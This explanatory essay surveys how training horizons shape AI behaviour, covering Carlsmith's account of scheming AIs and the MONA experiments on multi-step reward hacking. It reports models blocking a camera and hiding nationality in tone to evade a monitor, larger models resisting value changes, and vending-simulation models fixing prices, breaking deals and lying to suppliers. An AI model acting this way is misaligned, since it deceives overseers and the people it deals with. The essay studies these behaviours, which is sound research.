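*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) compared small learning programs that could see how much time was left in an episode with programs that could not. In one problem, an agent can stay where it is and earn nothing, or jump into a trap. It earns 1 point for jumping but loses 1 point for every later step in the trap. In a ten-step episode, an agent that can see the time left learns to wait for nine steps and jump on the tenth, much as the factory's AI melts its machines at the deadline. An agent that can't see the time left does best by never jumping.

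Seeing how much time is left also changes how much risk an agent takes. In another problem, a car is stuck in a queue, nine places from its exit. Waiting has a 50 percent chance of moving it forward one place. Overtaking has an 80 percent chance of moving it forward one place, but also a 10 percent chance of a crash, which ends the episode. With unlimited time, a car that always waits is certain to arrive, while one that always overtakes arrives 35 percent of the time. With nine steps left, always overtaking succeeds 13 percent of the time and always waiting 0.2 percent. The agent that could see the time learned to adjust its driving to the time and distance left. The agents that could not see it settled on a fixed mixture of waiting and overtaking for each position, and that mixture differed between training runs.

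How training handles the end of an episode matters as much as the episode's length. Many learning programs estimate how much reward is still to come from each state. When time runs out, the usual method counts that remaining reward as zero. Pardo and colleagues compared this method with *partial-episode bootstrapping*, which instead adds the agent's estimate of what it could have earned afterwards. They used a grid with a goal worth 50 points in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. The agent lost 1 point per move, and every episode lasted at most three steps.

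| Training method | What the agent learned |
|---|---|
| Time hidden, nothing counted after the limit | To head for the nearest goal, even with too little time to reach it |
| Time visible, nothing counted after the limit | To head for the nearest goal if there was time, and otherwise stay put |
| Time hidden, estimated later reward counted | To head for the goal worth 50, however far away |

All three agents had episodes of the same length, but only the one that could see the time behaved as if it had a three-step horizon. The agent trained with estimates of later reward behaved as if it had no deadline. The third agent's behaviour was not the best for either horizon, because it wasted points on journeys it couldn't finish and ignored the larger prize.

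Pardo and colleagues found the same contrast with a simulated one-legged robot that earns points by hopping forward. When the robot could see how many of its 300 steps were left, it threw itself forward at the end to gain extra distance, a move they call a "photo finish". It would have fallen over if the simulation had continued. With partial-episode bootstrapping, a robot trained on episodes of only 200 steps (about a second and a half) learned to hop for at least a million steps (about two hours).

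The discount factor in these experiments was used partly to help the agents learn. Without a discount, agents that couldn't see the time often failed to learn, because the same position led to very different total rewards depending on how much time was left. One version of the robot learned to stand still and collect the small bonus for staying upright. A discount reduces this problem, so a developer may choose one to make training stable rather than because later results matter less.

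### Which results training rewards

Developers usually call some convenient unit of activity an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls this the *intuitive episode*. He distinguishes it from the *incentivised episode*, the period over which training directly penalises a system for ignoring the results of its actions. If a training run lasts from January to July, nothing that happens later can affect the training, so the incentivised episode can't be longer than six months, and it may be much shorter. Carlsmith's definition counts only results that have already happened when the training adjusts the system, but he notes that predictions of later results can also produce a far-sighted system, even when episodes are short, as with the hopping robot.

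Training can encourage an AI to optimise over a longer period than the episode its designers have in mind, without anyone noticing. Carlsmith describes a game in which, each day, an agent can either take 1 point or give 10 points to the next day's agent. If each day is a separate episode, an agent maximising its reward for the episode should always take the point. Policy gradients, a common training method, produces agents that do. But in a 2020 experiment by Krueger and colleagues, another method, Q-learning, sometimes produced agents that gave the points away almost 90 percent of the time, even though the researchers had set it to ignore rewards from later episodes.

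This happens because Q-learning keeps a running average of the reward that came with each action. An agent that gives on most days also receives a gift on most days, so its average for giving includes many of those 10-point gifts. The method then rates giving highly, even though giving never increases the reward on the same day.

Language models provide a less artificial case. In its first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word or part of a word. The calculations it makes at one position in a text are also available when it predicts later words, and training rewards it for making calculations that help with those later predictions. The predictions are therefore not separate episodes, although they may appear to be. Carlsmith advises developers to examine a training procedure in detail, and to run experiments, before assuming they know what horizon it rewards.

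### Goals that reach beyond the episode

A system may also learn a goal that extends further into the future than anything its training rewards. Carlsmith compares this with human evolution. Evolution has been going on for a few billion years, so it can't have selected people for the effects of their actions a trillion years from now, but some people still care about those effects.

AI systems may learn goals that extend past the time limits they are given, partly because goals don't normally include a time limit. If developers give a system five minutes for each maths problem, it may learn the goal of solving the problem, which an answer in the sixth minute would still satisfy. Training would also have to teach the system to be indifferent to everything after five minutes.

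A system might also learn a limit in the wrong units. If an AI office assistant always has 100 clicks to finish a task in training, it may learn to optimise only for what happens within 100 clicks. Those clicks might take a few minutes in training but several weeks in an office where it has to wait for people to reply.

Carlsmith also considers a system that starts with a jumble of habits and impulses, tries to work out what it really wants, and settles on a very long-term goal. Some people have done something similar after studying moral philosophy. He is cautious about the comparison because many thoughtful people choose to focus on the near future, and because AI safety researchers who care about the distant future may too easily assume that any rational mind would agree with them.

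Training penalises goals that extend beyond the episode whenever they lead a system to give up reward within it, which is the main reason not to expect such goals. If the maths system spends its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within a century, it will get a low score, and training will make such letters less likely. Developers can also create these conflicts deliberately, which is a form of *adversarial training*. For example, the paperclip company could include machine-building machines in its training factory. The AI that cared about all future paperclips would then lose points by building more machines.

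Training an AI to have a limited horizon works best before the AI understands that it is in training. After that, an AI that cares about all future paperclips might make them for five years so that training doesn't change its goal. Carlsmith calls an AI that does well in training as part of a plan to gain power later a *schemer*. During training, a schemer could be very hard to distinguish from an AI with a five-year horizon.

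Training might even create long-term goals because they lead to scheming. A schemer has a reason to score as highly as possible, so a change that turned a less successful system into a schemer would raise its score. Carlsmith has doubts about this, because training makes many tiny changes and each one normally has to improve the score. He asks whether a tiny change to the brain of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family could make him devote himself to the distant future instead. But he doesn't rule it out, since people have wrongly argued that evolution's small steps could never produce an eye.

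Carlsmith estimated a 25 percent chance that an AI would scheme if it were somewhat better than human-level, pursued goals coherently, understood its situation, and had been trained with the standard methods of 2023 on varied, long tasks. He says this is an intuitive judgment, not the output of a model. He expects the risk to be lower with shorter tasks. He thinks month-long episodes make goals beyond the episode somewhat more likely, although they give a system no direct reason to care about distant galaxies.

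The argument from penalties seems strong only for long-term goals that often interfere with the training task. In the training factory without machine-building, the AI never loses a point for caring about all future paperclips. A short episode therefore protects against long-term goals only if the training also includes situations where those goals would change the AI's behaviour.

### Rewarding one step at a time

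Rewarding a short-sighted AI for steps that should bring benefits later may give it a long-term goal. Suppose a company rewards an AI every day for decisions that look good for the company's profits over the next ten years. If the company judged those decisions well enough, Carlsmith suggests, the highest-scoring AI might be one that really pursued long-term profit.

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tested a related method that aims to keep the judges in control of the long-term planning. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call it Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the reward for the current step and for all the later steps in the episode. MONA credits it only with

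$$r_t + a_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward for the current step and $a_t$ is an overseer's approval, which reflects how useful the overseer expects the step to be later. The overseer has to judge this without seeing how things turn out. The method is equivalent to using a discount factor of zero and adding the approval to the reward.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step *reward hacking*, in which a system takes several steps to get a high score in a way its designers would not want. If cheating at step two requires preparation at step one, ordinary training reinforces the preparation, while MONA reinforces it only if the overseer approves of it.

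Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods on three tasks. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. It earned reward for writing correct tests and passing them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct tests easy enough for poor programs to pass. Under MONA, it scored lower in training but wrote programs that did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

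The second task was to decide on loan applications without considering nationality. The model first rewrote each application to remove the nationality, then made its decision from the rewritten version. In the artificial data, cash flow predicted the correct decision 70 percent of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten version. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through tone instead, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Its decisions became much less accurate when the researchers changed only the nationality. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality, and the same change had no effect on it.

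In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality. The model still left nationality out of the text and conveyed it through the tone. Farquhar and colleagues think this is because the model tended not to mention nationality before the experiment began. Habits from earlier training can therefore survive later training that rewards the opposite.

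The third task was a small grid world in which an agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 for every step it takes. The episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. The agent can block the camera with one box and then get both boxes into the hole, which raises its total score if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents with a long horizon learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent did not. When the overseer's approval was less accurate, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to complete the task, but at a range of horizons it still did so without blocking the camera.

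A one-step horizon is not enough to prevent multi-step cheating if the approval depends on results. In another version of the loan task, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model finish each decision and used the outcome as the approval. During training, the model again learned to encode nationality in its tone, because this helped the copy. MONA also can't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as writing a program that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers.

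A drawback of this method is that the agent will not learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues gave the example of a 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first took for a mistake. They thought developers could still detect and correct cheating by the systems of early 2025, so they did not recommend MONA for those systems, but they expected that more capable ones might need it.

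In a follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) examined where the approval might come from in practice. In the original grid experiments, the overseer already knew the right behaviour. Heath replaced that overseer with a program that had to learn to tell good behaviour from cheating.

| Training | Blocked the camera | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
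| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that DeepMind released, and the third comes from Heath's own small experiments. The learned overseer prevented cheating, but its agent mostly failed at the task. Heath attributes this to too little training, since the best run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million for the original runs. An agent that can hardly push one box into a hole is unlikely to manage the longer trick with the camera, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

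MONA is good evidence that the training horizon affects which multi-step strategies a system learns, but it doesn't show that the system ends up caring only about the current step. Farquhar and colleagues point out that MONA removes one incentive to cheat, and that a model might still cheat because of a character it acquired in some other way. They also note that language models write coherent paragraphs even though they learned to predict one word at a time.

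### Language models' choices between sooner and later

Several groups have tried to measure language models' time preferences by asking them to choose between sums of money. *Utility Engineering* (2025) offered models a choice between \$1,000 now and a sum between \$500 and \$30,000 after a delay of one month to five years. The researchers used the answers to estimate the delayed sum that each model treated as equal to \$1,000 now. If that sum was \$2,000 for a delay of three years, for example, money three years away had half the weight of money now.

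The weights for GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, closely followed a hyperbolic curve, not an exponential one. As models became larger, the hyperbolic curve fitted better and the exponential curve fitted worse. The main analysis left out models whose answers were too inconsistent to produce a curve.

*Utility Engineering* concludes that larger models place considerable weight on the future, because their discounting is hyperbolic and a hyperbolic curve falls more slowly at long delays. But the shape of the curve doesn't settle how patient a model is. With a weight of $1/(1+t)$ after $t$ years, money five years away counts for 17 percent of its value, compared with 91 percent under a 2 percent annual discount. The hyperbolic weight is larger only after about 290 years, and the questions covered five years. If the results do reflect a stable preference, the more worrying implication may be that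 hyperbolic discounting would lead such a model to change its plans as time passed.

Other studies have reached different conclusions about whether models are more or less patient than people. *LLM economicus?* (2024) asked about sums of up to \$1,000 and delays from one month to 50 years, and found that every model tested discounted the future more steeply than people do. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) used a standard psychological questionnaire and found discount rates three to eight times lower than people's. By its figures, \$100 in a year would be worth about \$17 today to a typical person and between \$39 and \$63 to the models. Even the most patient of these models is far less patient than an AI with a 2 percent annual discount, for which the sum would be worth \$98.

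The studies used different models and questions, so both findings may be correct. Together, though, they make it hard to believe that language models in general have one characteristic discount rate. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also found that asking models to reason step by step made a small one less patient and a somewhat larger one more patient.

Prompts can change the answers too. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh et al., 2025) measured how much a model's choices moved between prompts that emphasised the present and prompts that emphasised the future. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later rewards when the prompt emphasised the future. Such adaptability is useful in an assistant that serves different users, but it also suggests that the answers partly reflect the role the prompt sets up.

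Answers to questions about money are hard to interpret because people can invest it. At 5 percent interest, \$1,000 today grows to \$1,276 in five years, so a model that chooses it over \$1,200 in five years may only be accounting for interest. A paperclip maximiser with no discount would make the same choice if it could invest the money and spend it on paperclips later. The models also don't receive the money, and their answers may reflect the large amount of text they were trained on by people who discount hyperbolically.

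A more direct test is to state a deadline and see whether a model respects it. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered 30 models a choice between \$20,000 in six months and a larger sum, up to \$500,000, in ten years. In some questions, the money had to be useful within one to five years, so only the smaller sum would arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, a small model, chose the larger sum about half the time. Its choice depended mostly on the order in which the options appeared, so it wasn't weighing them against each other. Only leading commercial models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, o3 and the Claude models, respected the deadline at least 95 percent of the time. The smaller Claude models did so with a simple either-or rule that failed for longer horizons.

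A model can represent the horizon it has been given and still not act on it, as Qwen3-4B did. Rios-Sialer and colleagues examined the model's internal activity and found that it grouped deadlines in order, from seconds to centuries. Altering that activity directly raised the odds of a long-term answer about 3.4 times, but stronger alterations made the model's writing worse.

These studies also don't show that patience leads to a desire for power. *Utility Engineering* also asked models to compare outcomes that would give an AI different amounts of power. Larger models, whose discounting was more clearly hyperbolic, were more strongly opposed to power that depended on physical force, although some capable models were exceptions. But a model that wanted power would have a reason to hide it. Larger models were also less willing to have their values changed, as an AI protecting a long-term goal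 would be, but *Utility Engineering* doesn't claim that current models actively resist such changes.

### A year of running a vending machine

A long task with a score at the end gives better evidence than hypothetical questions, because the system has to act on its horizon. The AI safety company Andon Labs created such a task, in which a language model runs a simulated vending machine. The original *Vending-Bench* (2025) tested whether models could stay coherent over a long period. Each job was simple, but the models' performance often got worse as the simulation went on. A model that forgets to restock after several months may have lost track of its plan, so such failures reveal little about its horizon.

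In the current version, Vending-Bench 2, the business lasts a simulated year. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* describes the rules. The model starts with \$500 and pays a fee of \$2 a day. It finds suppliers on the internet, negotiates with them by email, sets prices, and deals with late deliveries and refund requests. Its instructions emphasise making a profit, and its score is the bank balance at the end of the year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page gives each model's average over five runs.

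This is an end-state objective, so on the last day unsold drinks and loyal customers are worth as little as the factory's machines at its deadline. The best plan is to stop ordering once new stock would arrive too late to sell, then, on the final day, refuse refunds and sell whatever is left at any price.

The final balance alone can't show whether a model did any of this, because two models could finish with the same amount, one after a clearance sale and the other after a more profitable spring. *AutoVend* (2026) makes the general point that little can be learned from final results about why an agent succeeded or failed, and it introduces a larger vending test that also tracks performance over time and at individual sites. To find out whether a model had adopted the one-year horizon, researchers could compare its orders in the last few weeks of the year with its orders in the same weeks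 of an otherwise identical two-year simulation.

The newest results show more about how models treat others while pursuing a goal. In mid-2026, Andon Labs had three models run competing vending machines for a simulated year and let them email one another under pseudonyms. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), the models began to coordinate prices after learning that their machines would compete on a busy street in San Francisco. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, \$11,182.

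Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, far more than either of its two rivals, one of which was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Opus 5 agreed to fix prices while secretly lowering its own, and it lied to suppliers. The final bank balance includes no penalty for any of this.

But the three models did not behave equally badly, even though they had the same one-year horizon and the same measure of success. The objective allowed dishonesty, but how dishonest each model was must have depended on something else, such as its ability, its earlier training or whether it thought the competition was real. Cheating also doesn't guarantee a good score. According to Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs* page, another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, formed price-fixing cartels in most of its runs and still underperformed.
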